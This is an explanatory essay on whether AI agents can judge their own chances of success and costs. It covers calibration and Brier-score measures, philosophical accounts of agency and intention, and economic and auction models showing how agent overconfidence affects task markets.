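# Whether AI agents know their own abilities, and what it matters in markets

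## What it means for an agent to know its abilities, and how this is measured

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. People now use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and run everyday errands. When money depends on the outcome, or someone must choose among several agents, it matters whether an agent can estimate what it will accomplish and what resources it will use. Such an estimate is called a self-assessment. An agent knows its abilities, in the sense researchers can test, to the extent that its self-assessments match what then happens. This definition leaves open whether the model has any inner view of itself.

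Suppose customers cannot log in to a web shop, and its owner offers a coding agent $40 for a repair that passes the shop's tests and nothing for one that fails. Economists call the owner the principal, the party that wants the work done and chooses who does it. The agent can accept, decline or name another price. If an attempt uses $10 of computing, the expected payment equals the cost at a 25% chance of success (0.25 × $40 = $10). Above 25% the job is profitable on average, and below it the agent should decline. If the agent names its own price, its break-even bid is the lowest fee at which it expects not to lose money. This is the cost divided by the chance of success, or $20 at 50% and $12.50 at 80%. The agent has to estimate both the cost and its chance of success before it changes any code.

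### Why ability belongs to the whole agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers measure and bill a model's work in tokens. On its own, a model only produces text. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary for developers, gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. Testing an agent therefore tests both together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

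The difference is large enough to decide whether a job pays. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant from conflicting records, in up to five scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4% at its highest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least machine resources. Some models are much less sensitive to the scaffold than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 0.923 in one scaffold and 0.698 in another, while GLM-5.1's rate changed by less than 0.01.

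An agent can also have similar average scores in two scaffolds but solve different tasks in each. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares a Qwen model in two scaffolds on the same 570 cases, counting a case as solved if at least two of three attempts succeed. The model solved 75 cases only in one scaffold and 59 only in the other, so the totals differ by 16 cases but the outcomes differ on 134, nearly a quarter of the set. Because its chance of success depends on the scaffold, a model that knew exactly which cases it could solve in one would be wrong about those 134 cases if it assumed the same results in the other.

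The number of tokens an agent uses can also depend on its scaffold. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 in several scaffolds on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a benchmark of software repairs. It solved 96.0% of tasks in one scaffold, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in another, using 2.6 million. Another model, GLM-5.3, used about the same number of tokens in every scaffold.

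### Four things to estimate

An agent assessing a job might estimate whether anyone could do it, whether the agent itself will succeed, what the attempt will cost, or whether its finished work is correct. People often call all of these "confidence", but an agent can be right about one and wrong about another.

Whether a task is feasible depends only on the task, while whether an agent succeeds also depends on the agent. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. No agent could recover all eleven, so the right response is to report that the job is impossible. In the paper's notation, feasibility is f(τ) and success is c(τ, M, H), where τ is the task, M is the model and H is the harness. A weak agent may rightly judge that a repair is feasible but that its own attempt will probably fail.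 It should then decline the job without telling the owner that the repair is impossible. Repeated failure does not show whether the task or the agent is at fault, although Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

An agent's sensible self-assessment has to be a probability, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Koc and colleagues gave each combination of model, scaffold and setting three attempts at every task. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of these groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5%, so about a third of the groups had both passes and failures.

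An agent also has to estimate its costs separately from its chance of success. In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at about $0.19 each and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at about $1.10 each, so two agents with nearly the same chance of success would have very different break-even bids. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run of the same model in the same scaffold, so an agent that budgets only for successful attempts will bid too low.

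Whether finished work is correct depends partly on who judges it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 contributions written by AI. The share they would have merged was about 24 percentage points lower than the score from automatic tests. Tests can also reject correct work. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier version of their benchmark. In one of them, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". An agent under contract needs to estimate its chance of passing whatever check releases the payment.

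### Before, during and after the attempt

Estimates of whether an agent will succeed can change as work goes on. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a fault in a log-in service, a case much like the web shop's. Before any work, an agent with access to the code put the chance of success at 72%. Another, watching the repair in progress, put it at 78%. Once the repair was finished, one reviewer put it at 92%, and another, told to look for faults, put it at 85%. The repair failed. The forecasters were separate agents running on the same model as the agent that did the work, so the method measures what a model can tell about work done by a copy of itself.

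Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence from after-the-fact confidence. Only an estimate made in advance can help an agent decide whether to accept a job or what to charge. An estimate made during the work can help it decide when to stop or ask for help, and one made afterwards can help it decide whether to deliver. Later estimates can use more information. Some of the impossible tasks that Chen and colleagues built are "traps", in which the agent can discover the obstacle only after it starts reading the data, so an agent that accepts such a job and then stops has made no mistake.

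### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually test self-assessment by asking the agent to estimate its chance of success on each of many tasks. They then compare these estimates with the outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. The crudest check subtracts the actual success rate from the mean stated probability. A positive difference means the agent is overconfident, and a negative one means it is underconfident. Grading errors distort this figure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent will look overconfident if it solves a task with high confidence but a faulty answer key marks it wrong. When they removed 24 faulty tasks from a set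 of 50, the agents' measured calibration improved markedly.

A simple difference of averages also lets errors cancel, since an agent may be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against this. To compute it, one groups forecasts of similar probability, takes the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that groups with few cases give erratic values, and that ECE falls as the number of forecasts grows, even if calibration stays the same.

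A worse defect of ECE is that an agent can reduce it to zero by forecasting its average success rate on every task, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates the problem with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but knows more about the likely winner.

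The second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks one will solve than to those one will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen task the agent solved had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order counts, so an agent that gives 99% to everything it solves and 98% to everything it fails has a perfect AUROC.

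### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both qualities. For N tasks with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ it is the mean squared difference between them:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is 0 only when p = q, so the agent does best by stating the probability it believes. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, to give forecasters no reason to write down anything but what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he states only certainties without the skill to back them.

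A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster who always states the average success rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the tasks succeed but only 0.0475 when 5% do. Brier skill measures the improvement over that constant forecast as 1 − (Brier score) / (b(1 − b)), and a negative value means the forecasts were worse than the constant. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it to grade models on questions from a prediction market. Brier listed ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. These forecasts score 0.095 on today's scale, where scores are half as large as on his. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, so the Brier skill is about 0.55.

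### Ten tasks and two agents

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and each solve five. Agent A predicts a 50% chance of success on every task. Agent B predicts 90% on the five it goes on to solve and 70% on the five it fails.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated probability | 50% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 30 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
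| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill | 0 | 0 |

For A, every squared difference is 0.5² = 0.25. For B, half of them are 0.1² = 0.01 and the other half are 0.7² = 0.49, which also average 0.25. A Brier score equals the calibration error (here with squared gaps), minus the resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, plus b(1 − b), the score of the constant forecast. A has no calibration error and no resolution, while B has 0.25 of each, which cancel, so both score b(1 − b). *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this decomposition to examine models' self-assessments.

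Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1. If both agents accept every task, both end with nothing. A expected this, but B expected to earn $6. A buyer who knew B's record could still earn $5 by giving it only the tasks it rated at 90%, whereas A's forecasts can't show which five tasks to take. Calibration alone gives a market the right average for an agent, but choosing the right jobs for that agent also requires discrimination. B's ordering helps only buyers who have seen its record. A buyer who hadn't, comparing B's 70% with another agent's well-calibrated 60%, would give the task to B, which would fail it. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts on these same terms in one of several market experiments on such estimates.

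Even a better Brier score does not guarantee a better decision at a given price. *Probability Contracts* (2026) explains that the expected score averages losses over a range of possible costs, while an agent deciding on a job faces only one. Suppose the true chance of repairing the web shop is 30%. An agent that lowers its estimate from 60% to 20% gets closer to the truth and improves its expected score, but its estimate is now below the 25% line, so it turns down a job worth $2 on average.

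Calibration and discrimination have not improved together in agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers asked for the estimates after the work was complete, so the result bears directly on which work an agent should deliver and only indirectly on which jobs it should accept.

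## The argument that acting as an agent requires knowing one's abilities

In May 2026 Rohit Krishnan, a technology executive and essayist, published a short post about companies that cannot tell what they get for their spending on AI. Managers tell staff to use as much AI as they can, and staff use the most expensive models even for chores. Krishnan attributed both to the fact that no AI agent knows its own ability, and concluded that no AI agent can therefore be a true agent. His essay *Homo Agenticus*, titled after his name for AI agents as a new kind of economic actor, lists "very weak self-knowledge" among the ways they differ from people. He writes that an agent can understand a task and still misjudge its chance of completing it.

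The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A true agent knows its own abilities.
2. No present AI agent knows its own abilities.
3. Therefore no present AI agent is a true agent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 2 is empirical, and Krishnan's evidence for it comes from *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a test he built with the economist Andrey Fradkin. The six models tested forecast their own success and token use poorly, although two of them did slightly better than a constant forecast. Premise 1 is a claim about what an agent is, and it is hard to judge because Krishnan does not say what makes an agent "true".

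People use the word "agent" in at least three senses. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among acts it can perform. Philosophers of action usually mean someone who forms intentions and plans how to carry them out. Economists mean someone who works for a principal and typically knows more than the principal about their own skill and effort. The coding agent in the web-shop example chooses which file to open, plans a repair and works for the shop's owner, so it could count as an agent in all three senses. Each sense might require different self-knowledge. Krishnan's post suggests the economic sense, since it presents MarketBench as a test of whether a model can take part in a market.

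*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency by seven capacities that each come in degrees, whereas the word "true" also suggests a sharp line between agents and everything else. The paper calls even a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner agents of a modest kind. At least two of the seven capacities involve self-assessment: representing one's own state and available behaviours, and assigning expected values to those behaviours. On this account, an agent with poor self-knowledge is less developed but still an agent.

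### What an agent must know to reach a goal

The most exact account of what an agent needs to know to choose well comes from early research on computer planning. Planning programs of the time were built on the assumption that an agent could reach a goal whenever it was physically able to perform an action that would achieve it. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that on this assumption anyone with working fingers can open any safe, because they can physically dial the right combination, although most people don't know what it is. Similarly, someone may know that they can call Smith by dialling Smith's telephone number and still not know what to do, because they don't know whether the number is 221-1111 or 221-1112.

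Moore analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds, the states of affairs that are compatible with everything an agent knows. An agent A knows a statement P if P is true in all of them. He then wrote RES(E, P) to mean that an event E can happen and that P would be true if it did, and DO(A, c) for the event of A performing the action c. In this notation, a compact definition of ability is that A can bring about P if

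there is some action c such that A knows RES(DO(A, c), P).

An agent can know that some action would work without knowing which one. A burglar at a safe knows that some combination opens it, because that is true in every state of affairs he considers possible. But the combination differs across these states, so no single combination opens the safe in all of them, and he does not know which one to dial.

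This definition requires some self-knowledge. Because RES requires that the event can happen, A has to know that A is able to perform c. A locksmith who has the combination but does not know whether her injured hand can turn the dial would not meet the definition. Moore's theory therefore gives premise 1 some support, but less than Krishnan needs, because it ties the required knowledge to a particular goal. An agent may know enough to reach one goal but not another. For example, a coding agent may know how to list the files in a folder but be unable to say whether it will repair the log-in fault.

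The theory also does not account for chance. In Moore's logic an agent can only know what is true, and an action must work in every state of affairs the agent considers possible. An agent that succeeds in 60% of repairs like the web shop's does not know that its next attempt will succeed, so by the definition it cannot repair the fault, even if it correctly states its chance as 60%. Nor would a surgeon count as able to perform a risky operation. Covering such cases requires replacing knowledge that an act will work with an estimate of how likely it is to work. Chai and Railton's capacity for assigning expected values is closer to such an estimate, and so is the self-assessment that researchers measure in AI agents.

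Moore allowed for agents that start without the knowledge they need. A man who does not know the combination of a safe can still open it if he has the combination on a piece of paper, because he can plan to read the paper first. Someone who tests a liquid with litmus paper learns whether the liquid is acid only if he sees the colour of the paper, knows that the paper has been in the liquid, and knows how its colour depends on acidity. Similarly, a coding agent that runs a program's tests learns whether its repair works if it sees the result, knows which version of the code it tested, and knows what the tests check. An agent can reach a goal without knowing in advance whether its first idea will work, provided it knows how to find out. Its ignorance becomes a problem when it has to accept a job or name a price before it can find out.

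### Whether intending requires expecting to succeed

If agents are beings that intend and plan, premise 1 touches on an old dispute about whether someone can intend to do something without believing they will do it. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* reports wide agreement that intending involves some belief condition. Philosophers disagree about how strong it is. Dichter counts Elizabeth Anscombe, Gilbert Harman, Kieran Setiya and David Velleman among those who tie intention closely to belief.

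One argument that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it comes from an exchange imagined by Paul Grice. The lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* reproduce it. A man says he intends to go to a party tomorrow. His friend replies that she will see him there, and he answers that he may not go. If intending to go includes believing that one will, it is easy to see why his answer is odd. The notes also argue that people can rationally want two things they know they cannot both have, but cannot rationally intend both. If intentions include beliefs, this is because intending both means holding inconsistent beliefs.

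Donald Davidson gave the best-known counterexample in his essay *Intending* (1978). A man presses hard with his pen because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He has no confidence that the pressure will reach the tenth sheet. If all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally, though he never believed that he would. Defenders of the belief condition can answer that he intended only to press as hard as he could and merely hoped for the tenth copy. But that would mean people rarely intend to do anything difficult.

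In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. He still has good reason to shoot at both, since that improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits one, he hits it intentionally. Yet it would be irrational for him to intend to hit each target, because he knows he cannot hit both. Bratman concluded that a person can do something intentionally by aiming at it, without having a full intention to do it. A coding agent resembles this player when it tries two incompatible repairs in separate copies of a program, meaning to keep whichever passes the tests.

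None of these positions supports the demand that an agent's expectations be accurate. Even if the strictest theory is right and intending requires believing that one will succeed, an overconfident agent that gives every job a 99% chance of success always meets the requirement, while a well-calibrated agent that gives a hard job 30% does not. Other philosophers do require knowledge, but not of one's chances of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent as immediately aware of what it is doing and for what purpose. The man with the carbon paper is fully aware of both, although he cannot tell how the tenth copy will look.

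Grice's party example is nevertheless relevant to markets, because a second person makes plans based on what the first one says. The uncertainty of the man with the carbon paper harms nobody as long as he is writing for himself. If he sells ten copies to a customer who needs them in court the next morning, the customer has reason to ask how likely the tenth is to be legible, and the man is obliged to estimate his chances because he has promised the copies.

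### From listed equipment to uncertain skill

Long before language models existed, *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a system in which computers in a network share out tasks by negotiation, so no central program needs information about what every machine can do. A computer with a task to assign, called the manager, announces it to the others. Free computers compare the announcements they have received, choose a task they are suited to, and send a bid. The manager then ranks the bids and awards the contract.

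Smith's main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager with plenty of processing power but no sensors announces that it needs signals from its area. The announcement's eligibility specification requires bidders to have a sensor and be in area A. Each machine checks these conditions against facts about itself. An eligible machine waits for announcements from several managers, picks the nearest manager, and sends it a bid with its position and the names and types of its sensors. A machine that lacks necessary software can report this in its bid and receive the software with the contract. Managers can also ask for an immediate response, and a machine may reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it has ranked the task too low.

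A machine in this network knows its abilities very reliably because the designer has reduced them to a list of facts, such as whether it has a particular sensor. Its bid includes no probability of success, and the errors that worried Smith were about capacity. Bids were binding, so a machine with several bids outstanding might win more work than it could do at once and have to queue the contracts. If a contractor broke down, its manager could detect this and announce the task again.

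Language-model agents can answer questions of this kind too, since a scaffold can report whether its agent has internet access or permission to edit a file. But no list records whether an agent can repair a particular log-in fault. Fradkin and Krishnan draw this contrast with older computer markets, which worked when agents could price their own costs and constraints accurately. Agents now sell something closer to skilled labour, whose quality and cost vary with the model, the tools and the context of the job. The bidding rules of 1980 would still work for them, but they would have to estimate their abilities and costs, which earlier bidders could look up.

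### Why labour markets reward self-knowledge

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* that this kind of estimate will matter more as agents compete for jobs. They take metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to include assessing one's own skills, understanding what a task involves and judging one's strategies. They pair it with strategic reasoning, or reasoning about competitors, colleagues and employers.

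The argument rests on three features of labour markets that arise because people lack information about one another. Adverse selection occurs when employers cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring, so a wage suited to the average applicant may drive away the best. Moral hazard occurs when employers cannot see how hard someone works after hiring them. Reputation is the usual partial remedy, since a new employer can learn something about a worker's ability and effort from past results. An agent in such a market has to decide which jobs will suit it, which skills to advertise or improve, and whether a job it might fail is worth the risk to its record. All of these decisions depend on what it can do. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (2025) simulates a market with the same three features and names metacognition as one of three capabilities that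 competitive agents need.

This argument concerns what makes an agent succeed, since an agent without metacognition would still be working for a principal, only badly. Premise 2 is also odd given the textbook version of adverse selection, in which workers know their own quality and employers do not. Employers can then offer a contract that only a good worker would want, such as high pay for success and nothing for failure. Bad workers decline it because they know they would lose. If agents do not know their own quality, the contract no longer separates good agents from bad ones, because an incompetent agent that believes itself competent will accept it.

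### People, firms and programs that do not know their ability

Economists have studied several markets whose participants lack the self-knowledge that premise 1 demands. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a paper he first circulated in 1982, describes a manager whose talent nobody knows, the manager included. Output in each period is

y = η + a + ε,

where η is talent, a is effort and ε is luck. Employers see only the output. They and the manager start with the same belief about η and revise it as results come in, and competition among employers sets each period's wage equal to the output they expect. If everyone begins by estimating talent at 10, and output after subtracting the expected effort is 14, the new estimate lies somewhere in between. It is 12 if the original belief and a single result are equally reliable. The manager works hard early on in order to raise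 this estimate, and the employers allow for that. The market functions, and the manager is an agent in exactly the economist's sense, with no private information about talent at all.

Holmström's model is a direct counterexample to premise 1 if "knows its abilities" means knowing more than the principal. It gives much less support to the claim that an agent can act as one when its estimates are wrong. The manager is uncertain, but the shared belief about his ability is correct on average and is updated correctly on new evidence. The employer also pays the wage before seeing the result and so carries the risk. If the manager were paid only for successful projects, someone would have to estimate the chance of success before he could sensibly accept one, although the employer's estimate would serve as well as his own. The model also has only one kind of job, so the manager never has to know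 which jobs to take.

Boyan Jovanovic's *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982) models firms that enter a market knowing how costs are distributed among firms but not what their own costs are. Each period of operation gives a firm a noisy sign of its true costs. Firms expand after good signs and close after enough bad ones. The market ends up with efficient firms, even though none of them knew at the outset that it was efficient. By analogy, AI agents could start working without knowing their abilities, and which of them continue could depend on their results.

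Jovanovic's model requires a firm to remember its results, remain much the same from one period to the next, and stop when it expects further losses. AI agents meet these conditions only with help. Krishnan observes in *Homo Agenticus* that an agent's identity depends on its prompts, memory, logs and permissions. An agent that starts each job with an empty memory therefore learns nothing from its failures unless its operator keeps the records. A new version of the underlying AI model may make those records obsolete. Jovanovic also treats efficiency as a single number, whereas a coding agent may be good at one repair and very bad at another that looks similar. From the kind of experience he describes, the agent would learn its average success rate long before it learned which jobs to decline.

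In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers and seem to have had no self-knowledge at all. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices and a trade takes place when two offers cross. Under a budget rule, buyers could not bid more than a unit was worth to them, and sellers could not ask less than it cost them. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. When Gode and Sunder removed the budget rule, the market became markedly less efficient.

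In this experiment, the budget rule took the place of self-knowledge. The experimenters entered each trader's cost or value into the system, which blocked any offer that would lose money. A seller with a cost of $10 could ask for $11 or $150 at random, but never for $9. Nobody can impose the same rule on the web-shop agent without knowing its chance of success, because its break-even bid depends on that chance as well as on its costs. Gode and Sunder's traders, by contrast, exchanged identical units that always arrived. Their experiment still shows that the information need not come from the trader's own judgement, because the market's rules can supply it.

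Human beings remain a difficulty for premise 1, since they are agents if anyone is, and they often misjudge themselves. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If six more people entered than the market could hold, the entrants as a group lost $10. Ranks were random in some rounds and depended on skill at puzzles or trivia in others, and more people entered in the skill rounds. Most entrants expected the group to lose money but expected to make money themselves.

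Krishnan and Fradkin acknowledge in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Humans often lack private information about their own performance too, they write, and societies use reputation and liability to keep markets in order. This is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's shorter statement. If an overconfident restaurant owner is an agent, overconfidence does not disqualify a coding agent. Overconfidence can still do harm, though. Camerer and Lovallo's entrants lost money because of it, but the money was their own, so they had a reason to be more careful next time. When an AI agent takes a job that it cannot do, its operator or the customer bears the loss, and the agent changes its behaviour only if someone arranges for it to.

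### A weaker requirement

Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement about agents. Choosing requires knowing what some of one's actions will probably do, intending requires at most a belief that may well be mistaken, and markets can function even when participants don't know their own quality. But whoever decides whether an agent takes a job, and at what price, needs an estimate of the agent's chance of success and its costs that is accurate enough for that decision. The estimate may come from the agent, its operator's records or the rules of the market. An agent that has to decide alone, before anyone has collected records, must make the estimate itself.

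When the principal already has an estimate of what the agent can do, the agent's own estimate is useful only if it adds information. Fradkin and Krishnan begin with a simple model of two bidders who know for certain which tasks they can do, then relax that assumption. They write that in practice an agent needs only a signal that is "more informative, or at least not fully redundant" compared with the principal's.

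Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of the repairs a customer offers it, and each repair pays $40 on success and costs $20 to attempt. If the records show only this average, the agent should take every job, and it earns $4 per job on average (0.6 × $40 − $20). Now suppose half the jobs have a 90% chance of success, half have a 30% chance, and the agent can tell which is which. It takes the first kind, earning $16 per job on average, and declines the second, which would lose $8 per job on average. This raises its average earnings to $8 per job offered. If the customer's records already separated the two kinds of job, the agent's report of its chances would add no useful information.

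Fradkin and Krishnan consider the objection that AI models have little private information to report, because there are only a few leading models and whoever runs them can observe them directly. They reply that even when a model's design is public, nobody can fully predict from it which tasks the model will solve and how many tokens it will use. They add that an agent combines a model, a scaffold and context, and that its operator may know things about this combination that a customer does not.

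The second reply is stronger. A customer cannot see what an operator has stored in an agent's memory or which tools the operator has connected, and the agent may be able to use that information in its bid. The first reply shows only that outsiders are uncertain. The agent has private information only if it can also predict its own results better than they can, and a model that outsiders cannot predict may be unable to predict itself either.

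## How wrong self-assessment distorts an auction

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the best-known argument for letting markets rather than planners assign work. He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics omit such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the facts may change before a planner can use them. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

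That person also needs to know how his choices fit with everyone else's, and he can learn enough of this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin, and they don't need to.

In *Agent, Know Thyself!*, Fradkin and Krishnan apply this argument to AI agents. They imagine someone asking a research question in a chat that began three weeks ago, has branched four times, and has had its history condensed dozens of times. A router would have to understand all of that to pick the best agent for the next step. If agents bid for the step instead, each could judge its own fit and state a price. But an agent's bid is informative only if the agent knows roughly what it can do, just as a manufacturer who cuts back when tin gets more expensive knows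 roughly what tin is worth to him.

### Two agents and four rules

Fradkin and Krishnan formalize the argument with a model of two agents, a strong, expensive one (H) and a weak, cheap one (L). The buyer gains v if either agent completes the task. Before bidding, each agent learns whether it can do this particular task. Because the buyer pays only for success, an agent that can do the task bids its cost, and one that can't doesn't bid. The buyer hires the lowest bidder.

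Suppose a completed task is worth 10. H has an 80% chance of being able to do a task, and each attempt costs it 3. L has a 50% chance, independent of H's, and each attempt costs it 1. The table gives the value of the finished work minus the cost of all attempts.

| Who can do the task | Probability | Always H | Always L | Both at once | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
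| Only H | 0.4 | 7 | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| Only L | 0.1 | −3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **4** | **5** | **7.3** |

The market hires L whenever L can do the task, and H when only H can. Its average is therefore

p_L(v − c_L) + (1 − p_L) × p_H(v − c_H) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7 = 7.3.

It completes 90% of tasks, as many as running both agents at once, but spends 1.7 per task where running both costs 4.

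Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the result. If v > c_H > c_L > 0, the market does at least as well as each of the other three rules. It does strictly better than any rule that might choose the wrong agent, pay two agents when one would do, or pay for an attempt when neither can succeed. The proof compares the rules state by state, as the table does.

The proposition makes the strong assumption that each agent knows exactly which tasks it can do. The comparison also favours the market because the three other rules use no information about the particular task. A router that could tell which agents were capable would also score 7.3. Even without such knowledge, a buyer who can test the result could try L first and call H only if L fails. That completes 90% of tasks at an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, for an average score of 6.5. With these numbers, perfect self-knowledge is worth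 only 0.8 more per task than trial and error, provided that testing is cheap and reliable and the buyer can wait.

### What false claims cost

Suppose L wrongly claims that it can do every task. It wins every time because it is cheaper than H, so the market's results match the "Always L" column. The average falls from 7.3 to 4, below the 5 the buyer could get by always using H. The buyer pays L's price of 1 only on success and so keeps 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5 per task, while L loses 0.5. H is honest and would have completed most of the tasks that L fails, but it gets no work.

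The same mistake does much less damage if H makes it. L still takes every task it can do, and H wastes money only on the 10% of tasks that neither can do, so the average falls only to 7. Overconfidence is most harmful in a bidder whose low price lets it win.

L can also make many false claims before the market loses its advantage over always using H, which averages 5. If L claims every task it can do and a share x of those it cannot, the market averages 7.3 − 3.3x. This stays above 5 until x reaches about 0.7, when L claims 85% of all tasks but can complete only 50%. If L instead claimed a random half of the tasks, the market would average 4.8, and the buyer would do better by always using H, even though L would be right about its overall success rate.

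### The price an uncertain agent should ask

An agent that is unsure of success has to include the risk of failure in its price. In the web-shop example failure earned nothing, so the break-even bid was the cost divided by the chance of success. A contract may also impose a penalty for failure. If an agent with a chance p of success asks for a payment b, its expected profit is

p × b − (1 − p) × penalty − cost.

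Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and failure carries a penalty of $2. An agent with a true 80% chance of success should ask for ($0.10 + $0.40) / 0.8 = $0.625 to break even. If it believes its chance is 93%, it asks for about $0.26, and if it believes 63%, about $1.33. If no buyer will pay more than $1, an agent that estimates its chance below 70% prices itself out of the market, because the break-even bid at 70% is $1.

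The penalty makes the bid sensitive to the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Without it, the three bids would be $0.125, $0.11 and $0.16, and misjudging that chance would hardly change the price. Errors about cost have less effect here. An agent that knew its chance was 80% but thought the attempt would cost a cent would bid about $0.51. Cost errors would matter more on a job with expensive computing and a small penalty.

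Fradkin and Krishnan use this formula, with the same $2 penalty, in a simulated auction with one bidder at a time. The buyer's highest acceptable price is drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the agent bids below that limit, it gets the job and is paid the limit, so it has no reason to bid more than its break-even price. The agent in the example, bidding $0.625, would win 37.5% of the jobs and earn about 5.6 cents per job offered. If it believed its chance of success was 93%, it would win 74% of the jobs but earn only about a fifth of a cent per job offered, because the extra jobs all pay less than $0.625 and lose money. If it believed its chance was 63%, it would win nothing. Overestimating by 13 points is therefore almost as bad for profit as underestimating by 17, even though the overconfident agent would look the most successful if judged by jobs won.

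### Why the lowest price can be the wrong choice

When agents are uncertain whether they can do a task, the buyer needs to know each agent's chance of success as well as its price. Suppose L knows that it can do half of all tasks but not which half. If the buyer pays only for success and each attempt costs L 1, L breaks even by bidding 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is still below the 3 that H asks for a task it knows it can do. If the task is worth 10 to the buyer, hiring L gives the buyer 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4 on average, and hiring H gives 10 − 3 = 7.

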